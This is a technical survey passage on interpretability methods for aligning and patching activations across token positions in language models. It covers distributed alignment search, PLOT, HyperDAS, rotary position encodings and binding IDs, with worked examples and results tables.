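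A mismatch would not prove the schema circuit wrong, because hand-built circuits also have errors and gaps. The 63 additions that recovered GPT-2 small's errors are one example. Another comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.1 work out what the components of six published circuits do. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The study took the components as given, so it did not test whether PEAP finds them.

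Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The same concern applies to automatic schemas, because the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have included the roles that Wang and colleagues defined. If so, its schemas for indirect objects would be better than those it could write for an unfamiliar task.

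There is little evidence from new tasks. Feldhus and colleagues studied how models rate text. Their results support PEAP's edge scores, but they did not test schemas. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves position-aware circuit discovery to future work.

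## Learning which tokens to align

A researcher who uses roles or a schema decides which tokens correspond before patching. Alternatively, the researcher can specify a causal variable and a set of prompt pairs, then have a program search for tokens where patching changes the output as the high-level algorithm predicts.

Most of these methods build on distributed alignment search (DAS), which requires the researcher to choose the layer and token. The simplest extension repeats DAS at many tokens. Others search several tokens together, and the most flexible one chooses tokens separately for each pair of prompts. This removes the need for a template but makes a successful patch harder to interpret, because the method may have learned to control the model's output without finding a variable that the model uses.

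### What DAS learns

The studies of grammar described earlier used DAS with a single direction. In general, DAS learns k directions, which form the rows of a matrix R. Each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source vectors at the chosen layer and token, the patch is

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

Multiplying a vector by R gives its coordinates along the k directions, and the patch replaces only these. For each pair of prompts, the high-level algorithm supplies the answer y that the model should give after the swap. Training then adjusts R to minimise

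$$L = -\log p_{\text{patched}}(y \mid b)$$

where b is the base prompt.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and the network has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

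It answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the variable is the first input. Copying that variable from the source turns the base into (1, 1), so the answer should change to True.

The hidden vector is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying only the first neuron from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still answers False. But the direction (0.94, 0.34) has a coordinate of 0 in the base and 1 in the source. Patching along it gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer changes to True. The network stores the first input separately, along a direction that mixes both neurons.

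DAS finds such directions by training. Geiger and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that could serve as the variables "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" in a task that compares two pairs of shapes. The best groups reached 60% interchange intervention accuracy, while DAS reached 100%.

They also applied DAS to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They looked at only one token, a special marker that the model uses for its final classification, because a rotation over all the tokens would be too large. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so a full rotation matrix for one token has about 590,000 entries. For the joined vectors of 20 tokens, it would have about 236 million.

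### Sweeping over candidate sites

A researcher who does not know where a variable is can run DAS at every candidate site and keep the best one, but the compute required grows quickly. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports such a sweep on Gemma-2-2B as it answered multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Searching for two variables in 26 layers, with ten subspace sizes per layer, required 520 training runs. The sweep covered only the final token and took about eight and a half hours. At the same rate, covering every token of a 40-token prompt would take about two weeks.

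Sweeps take a lot of compute. A sweep over token indices also requires a fixed template, and a sweep over named roles requires someone to list the roles first.

Mueller and colleagues took this approach in their benchmark, trying only a few named tokens. In multiple-choice questions, this was enough to find a variable for the position of the correct option. DAS reached 91–100% interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer in three models. In two-digit addition, they looked for the carried 1 at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. Accuracy reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at chance in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable or may encode it nonlinearly. The variable could also be at a token they didn't test.

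A moderately good score can mislead in the other direction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between symbols in the prompt. Using DAS, they located the final answer almost perfectly at the output position, but they also found an earlier site where patching gave the predicted result about 78% of the time.

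That earlier site held only C. "A and B" is false for about three quarters of the inputs, and the final answer is then the same as C, so copying C looks like copying the answer. Li and colleagues discovered this by patching between many pairs of inputs. They linked two inputs if patches in both directions gave the predicted answers, then examined the densely linked groups. In one group, "A and B" was always false. A researcher who looked only at the 78% could have concluded that the model had mostly worked out its answer by that point.

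### One subspace for the whole prompt

A researcher can join the tokens' vectors into one long vector and run DAS on that, instead of testing each token separately. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did this with GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Every prompt has the form "X+Y+Z=", which makes six tokens (five, according to one passage of the paper), so the joined vector has 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. They searched this vector for subspaces of up to 256 dimensions.

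To see what this permits, divide R into one block for each of the n tokens, so that $R = [R_1, \dots, R_n]$. The patch at token i is then

$$h_i^b \leftarrow h_i^b + R_i^\top \sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j (h_j^s - h_j^b)$$

The sum collects the difference between source and base over all the tokens, and $R_i^\top$ writes some of it to token i. So a variable can be spread over several tokens, and the patch can read a difference at one token and write it to another.

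Through layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, X + Y scored higher than the other two partial sums, perhaps because a model that reads from left to right can combine X and Y before it reaches Z. No partial sum was fully accurate in those layers, so the model probably doesn't follow the same sequence of steps for every input. The total scored perfectly at every layer, but only trivially, because a patch that copies everything relevant to the answer will always produce the source's answer.

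The joined vector requires all prompts to have the same length. $R_5$ applies to the fifth token, and a prompt that adds a fourth number would have two tokens with no blocks. A second task in the same paper, on Boolean logic, also uses prompts of a fixed length, 15 tokens. A researcher could keep the number of blocks constant by labelling spans and pooling the vectors in each one, but this again assumes that a span acts as a unit.

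### Matching variables to sites by their effects

PLOT speeds up the search by comparing the effects of patches. A site is any part of the network that a researcher can patch, such as a neuron, a group of coordinates or the whole vector at one layer. Chang and colleagues patch each site on a set of prompt pairs and record how the output changes. They make the corresponding swap for each variable in the high-level algorithm and record those changes too. The resulting lists of numbers, called effect signatures, can be compared directly, even though variables and sites are different kinds of things.

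The invented signatures below record only how much each swap changes the output on three pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variable B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Site 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Site 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Site 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variable A has a squared distance of 0.06 to site 1 and 1.71 to site 2. Variable B has a squared distance of 1.66 to site 1 and 0.11 to site 2. A therefore matches site 1, and B matches site 2.

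Chang and colleagues make all the matches together with optimal transport, a method for moving weight from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. If $u_i$ is the signature of variable i and $v_j$ the signature of site j, the method chooses non-negative weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

plus a term that smooths the weights and makes them faster to compute. In the standard version, every variable gives out the same total weight and every site receives the same total. Site 3 would then have to receive a third of the weight, although patching it does nothing. An unbalanced version lets such sites receive less.

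Chang and colleagues matched the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B at the final token to two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. For the option's position, standard transport selected layer 6 in all five runs, but patching that layer never gave the predicted answer. Unbalanced transport selected layer 17 or 19, where patching gave it 69–78% of the time.

After choosing a site, PLOT can divide it into smaller parts and match again. It then patches the highest-weighted parts together, each in proportion to its weight, and scales the patch by an overall strength. The researcher can instead run DAS at the chosen layer. The table gives average results for the multiple-choice task.

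| Method | Option's position | Option's letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT in two stages | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 67.5 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25.3 |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 509.6 |

Choosing the layer with PLOT kept most of the full sweep's accuracy and took about a twentieth of the time. Optimal transport may not be essential to this. Chang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler rule in a version that patches ordinary coordinates. The rule ranks each site by how often patching it gives the predicted answer. It averaged 85.3%, compared with 83.3% and 86.2% for optimal transport with two kinds of signature.

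PLOT's own patches also allow more freedom than an ordinary swap. The search for Gemma-2-2B combined at most five parts but tried strengths up to 30. Since the weights on these parts sum to 1, any strength above 5 pushes at least one part beyond its value in the source, possibly into a state the model never reaches on real text.

The test closest to a search over tokens used a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit numbers by reading one pair of bits at a time. The addition has three internal carries and takes four time steps. PLOT followed by DAS reached 99.1% accuracy in 15 seconds, while running DAS at every time step took 55 seconds to reach the same accuracy. In the run the paper illustrates, PLOT assigned each carry to the step that computes it.

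However, all the inputs to that network have four steps, and the language-model test did not search over tokens. Signatures combine effects over many prompt pairs, so a site has to mean the same thing in every pair. PLOT could therefore choose quickly among roles or spans, but somebody would have to name them first.

### How HyperDAS chooses tokens

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens, so researchers don't have to name them. This network is a hypernetwork, meaning its outputs set the parameters of another computation, here a DAS patch. It takes a written description of the variable and the base and source prompts, and works at one layer of the model under study.

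1. **Encode the description.** A transformer with eight layers reads a phrase such as "the country a city is in". It can also attend to the studied model's activations on both prompts. Its output is a vector e.
2. **Score pairs of tokens.** For each base token i and source token j, the hypernetwork combines the two tokens' activations and compares the result with e. It also computes a score for leaving token i unchanged. A softmax turns the scores for each base token into weights $G_{ij}$ that add up to 1, with $G_{i0}$ as the weight on no change.
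3. **Choose a subspace.** The hypernetwork computes a vector v from e and uses it to reflect a shared set of directions $R_0$. The result, $R = R_0(I - 2vv^\top / v^\top v)$, still has rows of length 1 at right angles. The main experiments use 128 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.
4. **Patch.** Each base token moves towards a weighted mixture of its own vector and the source vectors:

$$\tilde{h}_i = G_{i0} h_i^b + \sum_{j} G_{ij} h_j^s, \qquad h_i^b \leftarrow h_i^b + R^\top (R\tilde{h}_i - R h_i^b)$$

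The scores depend on the contents of the activations, not on an index, so the matrix G can have any number of rows and columns. The two prompts can therefore differ in length and wording.

Training needs smooth weights, because gradient descent cannot adjust a choice that is simply on or off. In the final test, however, the researchers want clear pairs of tokens. They therefore add a penalty during training for source tokens that spread over several base tokens. With C source tokens and $S_j = \sum_i G_{ij}$, it is

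$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{j\,:\,S_j > 1} S_j$$

The penalty's weight is zero for the first half of training, then rises steadily to 1.5. At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pair only if the pair's weight is the largest in both its row and its column. It gives each kept pair a weight of 1 and leaves all other base tokens unchanged.

In this example, the base prompt is "Vienna is in", the source prompt is "I love Paris" and the variable is "country". The tokeniser splits "Vienna" into "Vie" and "nna". For simplicity, we assume that R has a single direction and that the coordinate along it is 10 at "Paris" and 0 at "I" and "love". With invented weights, the patch works as follows.

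| Base token | "I" | "love" | "Paris" | No change | Coordinate before | After weighted patch | After final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vie | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| nna | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 8.2 | 10 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new coordinate at "nna" is 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.2. The weights on "Paris" add up to 1.5, so the penalty is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. In the final choice, only the pair "nna" and "Paris" has the largest weight in both its row and its column.

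During training, the value from "Paris" reaches all four base tokens, but in the final test it reaches only "nna". If the correct answer depended on the small changes at the other tokens, the patch would succeed in training and fail in the test.

Sun and colleagues also tried a symmetric version. The original always gives the scoring function the base vector first and the source vector second, so the function can learn to select different kinds of token in the two prompts. The symmetric version randomly reverses that order during training, which makes the function more likely to select the same kind in both.

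### Scores on RAVEL

The main tests use RAVEL, the benchmark for separating an entity's attributes. Suppose the base prompt asks for Albert Einstein's field of study and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Patching "field of study" should change the answer from physics to chemistry, while patching "birth year" should leave it as physics. The Cause score is the share of patches that change the answer when they should, and the Iso score is the share that leave it unchanged when they should. The Disentangle score is their average.

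The baseline is multi-task DAS (MDAS), which trains a subspace for both goals but always patches the last token of the entity. Both methods ran on Llama-3-8B, and the table uses each method's best layer between 10 and 15. Each domain's score is the average of its published Cause and Iso scores.

| Domain | MDAS, fixed token | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
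| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Published mean | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS gained most on cities and verbs and almost nothing on Nobel laureates. It patched more than one token in 53% of cases, which the one-to-one rule allows as long as each base token has its own source token. The gain may therefore come partly from patching more tokens and partly from choosing better ones. A baseline that patched all the tokens of the entity would help separate these effects.

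These results come from a separate hypernetwork for each domain. A single HyperDAS for all five domains scored 80.7, still above the baseline. A single symmetric version scored only 54.8, the average of a mean Iso score of 97.6 and a mean Cause score of 12.0. A patch that never changed anything would get a Disentangle score of 50, with 100 on Iso and 0 on Cause. To avoid obscuring this kind of failure in an average, Chang and colleagues evaluate pairs that should change the answer separately from pairs that should not in their own tests.

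HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one round of training on the country attribute. But MDAS trains at only one token, so trying three tokens with MDAS would take more computation than HyperDAS, which covers every token. HyperDAS still needs a separate run for each layer. It also needs 68 GB of memory with Llama-3-8B, compared with about 20 GB for MDAS on one attribute. Training MDAS on all 23 attributes at once would take about 110 GB, though a researcher could train on them one at a time.

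### Finding a variable or steering the model

With ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses the token in advance and uses one subspace for every prompt, so there are few ways to succeed by accident. HyperDAS can vary both for each pair of prompts, so it might learn to produce the right answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Sun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and take several steps to address it.

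A high score during training does not answer the objection. Three versions of HyperDAS, trained on occupations with different amounts of the sparsity penalty, all had a Disentangle score of about 94% with weighted patches. With no penalty, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base tokens. With too much, it blended all the source vectors. Both versions failed when they had to pair tokens one to one. Requiring one-to-one pairs therefore removes some ways of steering the model, though a one-to-one patch could still steer it.

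HyperDAS could also have exploited the way RAVEL tests isolation. Suppose the description is "latitude" and the base prompt ends "is a city in the country of". The intervention should leave the output unchanged, because the prompt is about country. A hypernetwork with access to the whole prompt could learn to patch only when the description matches the attribute being queried, and so score well without separating latitude from country. Sun and colleagues observed this shortcut in training.

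They prevented it by hiding the base prompt's activations from HyperDAS, starting at the mention of the attribute. Llama reads from left to right, so the remaining activations cannot contain the hidden words. This is a strong safeguard, although the question might still be partly predictable from earlier wording. HyperDAS also cannot patch the hidden tokens, so it could miss a variable that the model stores there.

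If a model stores a city's country at one token, a researcher should be able to both read and change the value there. The original HyperDAS often uses different tokens for reading and writing. For cities with three-token names, it read from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but mostly wrote to the second-to-last token of the base prompt. The symmetric version used the last token for both.

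This mismatch is the clearest sign that HyperDAS may be steering. It could also have a harmless explanation, that later layers copy the new value from the second-to-last token to the last one, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. The mismatch is unnecessary for cities, where the symmetric version scored slightly higher. Verbs account for 6.7 of the 7.8 points by which the original outscores the symmetric version overall.

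On verbs, the symmetric version scored 62.6, while MDAS, which always reads and writes at the last token of the entity, scored 77.0. A symmetric alignment that scores at least 77.0 therefore exists, but training did not find it. The low score does not show that verbs need different tokens for reading and writing, though there is also no evidence that a symmetric patch could reach the original version's 96.0.

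**Token selection by layer.** For cities, Sun and colleagues examined which tokens HyperDAS weighted most at layers 7, 15 and 29. It consistently selected the entity in the source prompt, but its selections in the base prompt varied by layer. At layer 15 it usually selected the entity, which agrees with earlier findings about where models store such facts. At layer 7 its selections were erratic and included the beginning-of-text token. At layer 29 it often selected punctuation in JSON prompts.

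The choices at layer 29 could mean that the information has moved to the punctuation, as it moved to the comma in the docstring model. Or the entity's own token could have stopped affecting the answer by that layer, and HyperDAS found another place from which to influence it. Patching from the punctuation in the source prompt would help to tell these apart, because that should also work if the model stores the country there.

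Because the encoder can attend to both prompts, HyperDAS can use a different subspace for each pair of prompts. The vectors v it produced for cities were all fairly similar, but vectors for the same attribute were closer together than vectors for different attributes. Latitude and longitude had very similar vectors, as expected of related attributes. This suggests that the subspaces depend partly on the attribute and not only on the pair.

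Sun and colleagues also removed the encoder's access to the prompts, so that the subspace depended only on the description. The score on cities fell from 82.4 to 76.1. MDAS scored 66.9, so about 60% of the gain over MDAS remained with one subspace per attribute. This is perhaps the best evidence that choosing tokens is useful in itself. The other 40% came from letting the subspace vary with the prompt, which is the part of the method hardest to interpret as finding a single variable.

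The test prompts did not appear in training, so HyperDAS could not simply have memorised them. The same entities probably did appear, since the training and test sets each contain, for example, 928 Nobel laureates and 563 physical objects. HyperDAS could have learned something specific to each entity, so a test on new entities would be more convincing.

Even ordinary DAS can manipulate a network that has learned nothing, if the hidden layer is large enough. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task of comparing pairs. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it had many more random directions to choose from. Sun and colleagues report no test on random-weight networks for HyperDAS, which searches over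 tokens as well as directions.

A patch that works perfectly can also misidentify the variable. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but they could then split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace stored the two words, and the model may not yet have computed the relation between them. The patch still worked because replacing both words changes the answer in the same way as replacing the relation.

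HyperDAS's lead over the fixed-token baseline, MDAS, does not prove that HyperDAS has found the right variable, because the baseline has its own weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained MDAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. On new examples, only 14.3% of patches gave the predicted answer. Patches worked mainly between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking cities, with about 98% accuracy in each group. But swapping cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so this success is little evidence that the subspace can transfer a different language to the base prompt.

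Mueller and colleagues reported up to 70% for the same attribute and model, using ordinary DAS. Half of their test prompts ask about a different attribute and so require no change, which probably explains part of the difference. Testing HyperDAS with Li and colleagues' method of linking inputs would also be useful, because it could show whether the patches succeed across languages or only within a single language.

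A more direct test would separate finding the tokens from testing for the variable, as Chang and colleagues do when they use PLOT to choose a layer and then train DAS there. A researcher could run HyperDAS and turn its most frequent token choices into a fixed rule, such as "the second-to-last token of the entity". They could then use ordinary DAS to learn one subspace at those tokens and test it on new entities. If the score stayed high, it could not be because the tokens or the subspace were adjusted to each pair of prompts.

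## Moving an activation to a different position in the sequence

Hand-assigned roles, schemas and learned alignments such as HyperDAS all match source tokens to base tokens. When the matched tokens have different indices, the patch moves an activation to a new position. In the earlier pair of sentences, the correct patch takes the vector at "Tom", position 7 of the source, and puts it at position 5 of the base. This is a fair test only if the vector has the same effect at position 5 as at position 7.

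That assumption can fail because the vector still contains the old index from the model's position encoding, or because it describes the token's place in the sentence, for example that "Tom" was the second name.

### Absolute and rotary position encodings

GPT-2 learns a separate embedding for each position, so its residual stream at position i starts as

$$h^0_i = e_i + p_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token and $p_i$ the embedding of the position. If a researcher copies this vector from "Tom" to position 5 of the base, that position receives $p_7$. The base's own position 7, the word "to", has $p_7$ as well, and no token has $p_5$. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so the old index can persist unless some layer cancels it.

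The Llama and Pythia families instead use rotary position embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). At every layer, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. It does not rotate the values, as the equations in *Translution* (2025) show. The method adds nothing to the residual stream.

The rotation acts on pairs of dimensions. For one pair, the matrix for position m is

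$$R_m = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

where θ is the angle per position. Let q be the query at position t and k the key at position i, both before rotation. Their match, which goes into the softmax after scaling, is

$$(R_t q)^\top (R_i k) = q^\top R_t^\top R_i\, k = q^\top R_{i-t}\, k$$

because $R_t^\top$ turns a vector back by the angle that $R_t$ turned it forward. The match depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on either index alone.

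### Which patches keep the old position

Suppose a researcher copies a residual vector x from source position i to base position j, and a head at a later position t attends to it. The model computes the key after the patch, so it rotates the key for position j:

$$q^\top R_{j-t}\, W_K x$$

Here $W_K$ is the matrix that turns a residual vector into a key. If the researcher copies the finished key instead, the source run has already rotated it for position i, and the match becomes

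$$q^\top R_{i-t}\, W_K x$$

In the two sentences used earlier, the indirect object is at position 7 and END is at position 17 in the source, and they are at positions 5 and 15 in the base. Let θ be 30° and let both q and k be (1, 0) before rotation.

| Run | Query rotated for | Key rotated for | Rotated query | Rotated key | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, no patch | 17 | 7 | (−0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.5 |
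| Base, residual vector patched | 15 | 5 | (0, 1) | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Base, rotated key patched | 15 | 7 | (0, 1) | (−0.87, −0.5) | −0.5 |

END comes ten tokens after the indirect object in both sentences, so patching the residual vector reproduces the match from the source run. The copied key still has the angle for position 7. That position is eight tokens before END in the base, so the match changes sign. Multiplying the copied key by $R_{j-i}$ would correct this.

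The error is large here because the pair turns quickly. For a pair that turns 0.1° per position, the same mistake would change the match by less than 0.0001. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B uses its slowest pairs mainly for token content. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how some models leave part of each query and key unrotated. Keeping the rotation from the old position should therefore do the most harm to heads that rely on exact distances.

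PEAP copies keys and queries between matching positions in the source and base prompts, so their rotations remain correct. Extending it to prompts of unequal length would require rotating each key and query again for its new position. Head outputs don't need this because they are averages of unrotated values.

With rotary embeddings, a token's starting vector does not contain its position index, but vectors after the first layer can still contain information about order. This is because attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each vector, and the distances between tokens affect what they add.

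### Requests and rules that survive the move

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) moved activations between prompts that could differ in wording and layout. Each prompt contains a context, such as a story set in Valencia, and a request, such as "What is the city of the story?" They copied the whole residual vector from the last token of one prompt to the last token of another, one layer at a time.

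In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 left the base prompt's answer unchanged, and patching after layer 27 produced the source prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source's question about the base's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching.

Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 retrieval tasks and kept the 106 model-task combinations where the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, the probability of the answer to the source's request in the base's context was at least 70% of the probability the model normally assigns to a correct answer. In large models, the method worked poorly on induction tasks, which require continuing a repeated pattern. Variengien and Winsor suggest that these models process the request and retrieve the answer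 in overlapping layers, so no layer holds the request alone, in which case the failure is unrelated to position.

One dataset puts the question before the story in some prompts and after it in others. Request-patching also worked between these layouts, which is good evidence that the copied vector describes what to look for rather than where the answer was in the source prompt. It worked in GPT-2 small as well, so absolute position embeddings did not stop the vector from having its effect at a different position. But the averages combine all pairs of prompts, so they do not show whether patching works less well when the vector is moved farther.

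In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) moved activations by known distances. In the paper's task, each example consists of three words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model must supply the last word of a new pattern. Each example takes up six tokens, including separators, so the final token comes 60 positions later in a prompt with ten examples than in a prompt with none.

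Wessel copied the outputs of selected attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none, moving them 54 or 60 positions. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the corresponding word. The abstraction heads act on the examples, so a prompt without examples has no matching position to copy their outputs into. The table gives accuracy on ABA patterns.

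| Model | Examples in base | No patch | All selected heads | Random heads | Induction heads, shared words | Induction heads, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 0 | 1.0% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1 | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 | 2.5% | 72.0% | 5.0% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 59.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
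| Qwen 3-4B | 0 | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 | 27.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In the main condition, the source and base shared words, so the retrieval heads could have carried over the answer itself. The last column is stronger evidence that the rule survived the move, because the source and base there had no words in common. Without shared words, the effect was just as strong in Llama but weaker in Gemma and Qwen.

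Gemma reaches 99% with ten real examples, so the patches did not fully restore performance. Wessel suggests that the selection missed some early heads that serve both rules. Moving the activations could also have lowered performance. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the number of examples and the distance changed together.

### The same vector at a new index

With rotary embeddings, researchers can change a token's index without changing its vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) did this in LLaMA-30B. Each prompt has one sentence per person, such as one that puts Alice in the capital of France and one that puts Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then a question about one person's city. Feng and Steinhardt left the vectors for the two names unchanged but changed their rotations, moving the names past each other step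 by step until they had swapped positions.

Over 100 contexts, this had almost no effect on the probability of the correct city. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, making a country more likely at later positions, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, which could arise because rotary attention tends to weaken with distance.

The model instead matches people to countries through what Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs. The vectors for "Alice" and "France" share one ID, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then swapped the countries' IDs by adding this difference to one country's vector and subtracting it from the other's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as it should if the model now linked each person to the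 other country. Swapping the names' IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

A binding ID records order and stays in an activation when the activation moves to a different index, so a role-matched patch can fail. For example, a role map with only one role for "country" might match the second country in the source to the first in the base, and the copied vector would then carry the wrong ID. When Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same ID, accuracy fell to chance.

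The IDs also transfer between sentence structures. Feng and Steinhardt took ID differences from prompts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" and used them in the original format, with three people. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for differences from the original format and 30% with no IDs added back. Relying on order may work less well in long lists, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that retrieval by list position becomes unreliable for middle items as the list grows, and that models supplement it with other mechanisms.

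### Counting words and tokens

Other vectors may encode a position in the sentence that differs from the token index. Nanda tested this with a quick experiment in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*. Nanda gave GPT-2 small a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long, then trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict a word's place among the seven from the residual vector after layer 3 at the word's last token.

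Because the words vary in length, the token at position 23 might end the second word in one prompt and the third in another. Even among tokens at the same index, the probe's predictions favoured the correct word, most clearly for the first few words. The probe was trained on 10,000 vectors and tested on words absent from its training data.

The result is suggestive but weak. Nanda did not record the accuracy or balance the data, so the token index still helps predict the word's position. The probe might also detect whether the token begins with a space, which in this setup identifies one-token words. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. If GPT-2 uses this information, moving a vector from the third word of one sentence to the fifth word of another would carry over the wrong word position.

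Sometimes a network uses a token's index, which patching the token's vector does not change. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) reports signs of this in two-layer transformers that read a number of "D" tokens and a trigger, then have to produce the same number of "R" tokens. In the ordinary version of the task, the trigger's index reveals the count. In the variable-length version, filler tokens appear at random among the "D" tokens, so the network can no longer rely on the index.

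Grant and colleagues proposed that the network gives each token a value (+1 for "D", −1 for "R" and 0 for filler) and stops when the sum reaches 0. They used DAS to copy this value between tokens, choosing the source and base positions independently. For networks with rotary embeddings, interchange intervention accuracy was 80.0% after ordinary training and 93.5% after variable-length training. They conclude that the networks given ordinary training rely partly on position. Changing one token's value doesn't move the trigger, so the patch would only partly affect a network that gets the count from the trigger's index.

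Accuracy also rose in networks with no position encoding, from 88.2% to 98.2%, so much of the improvement may have another cause. Such networks can still learn some positional information, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. (The table labels the higher scores as a different task, but the rotary score matches the one the text gives for variable-length training.)

In another test, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the latest token, after the first layer, with one from an independently chosen step of another sequence. The networks still followed the original sequence in 96.4% of cases after ordinary training and 94.9% after variable-length training. These networks recompute the count from earlier tokens at every step, so the vector held no running count to transfer. A patch that has so little effect can't show whether moving a vector damages it.

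### Vectors the model would not normally produce

A moved vector can carry the right content and still fail because the model never normally processes such a vector in that position. The start of a prompt is an obvious place for this to happen. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* reports that, in one pair of dimensions in Gemma 7B, the match between an ordinary query and an ordinary key is about −85.5, while the match between an ordinary query and the key of the special token that starts every text is +24.9. Moving that token's vector into the middle of a sentence could therefore draw attention away from other tokens.

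The size of a moved activation can also affect the result. Wessel averaged the output of each of 29 heads over prompts with ten examples, summed the averages into one vector per rule, and added a multiple of this vector at the final token of prompts with no examples. Accuracy on ABA patterns in Gemma depended heavily on the multiplier, even though the vector's direction stayed the same.

| Multiplier | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
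|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% | 21.5% |

The collapse at 100 is not due to a loss of content. A random vector as large as the one that gave 86.0% left almost no correct answers on either rule. The best result used a vector 25 times the size of the natural one, so success here does not mean the model was in a normal state.

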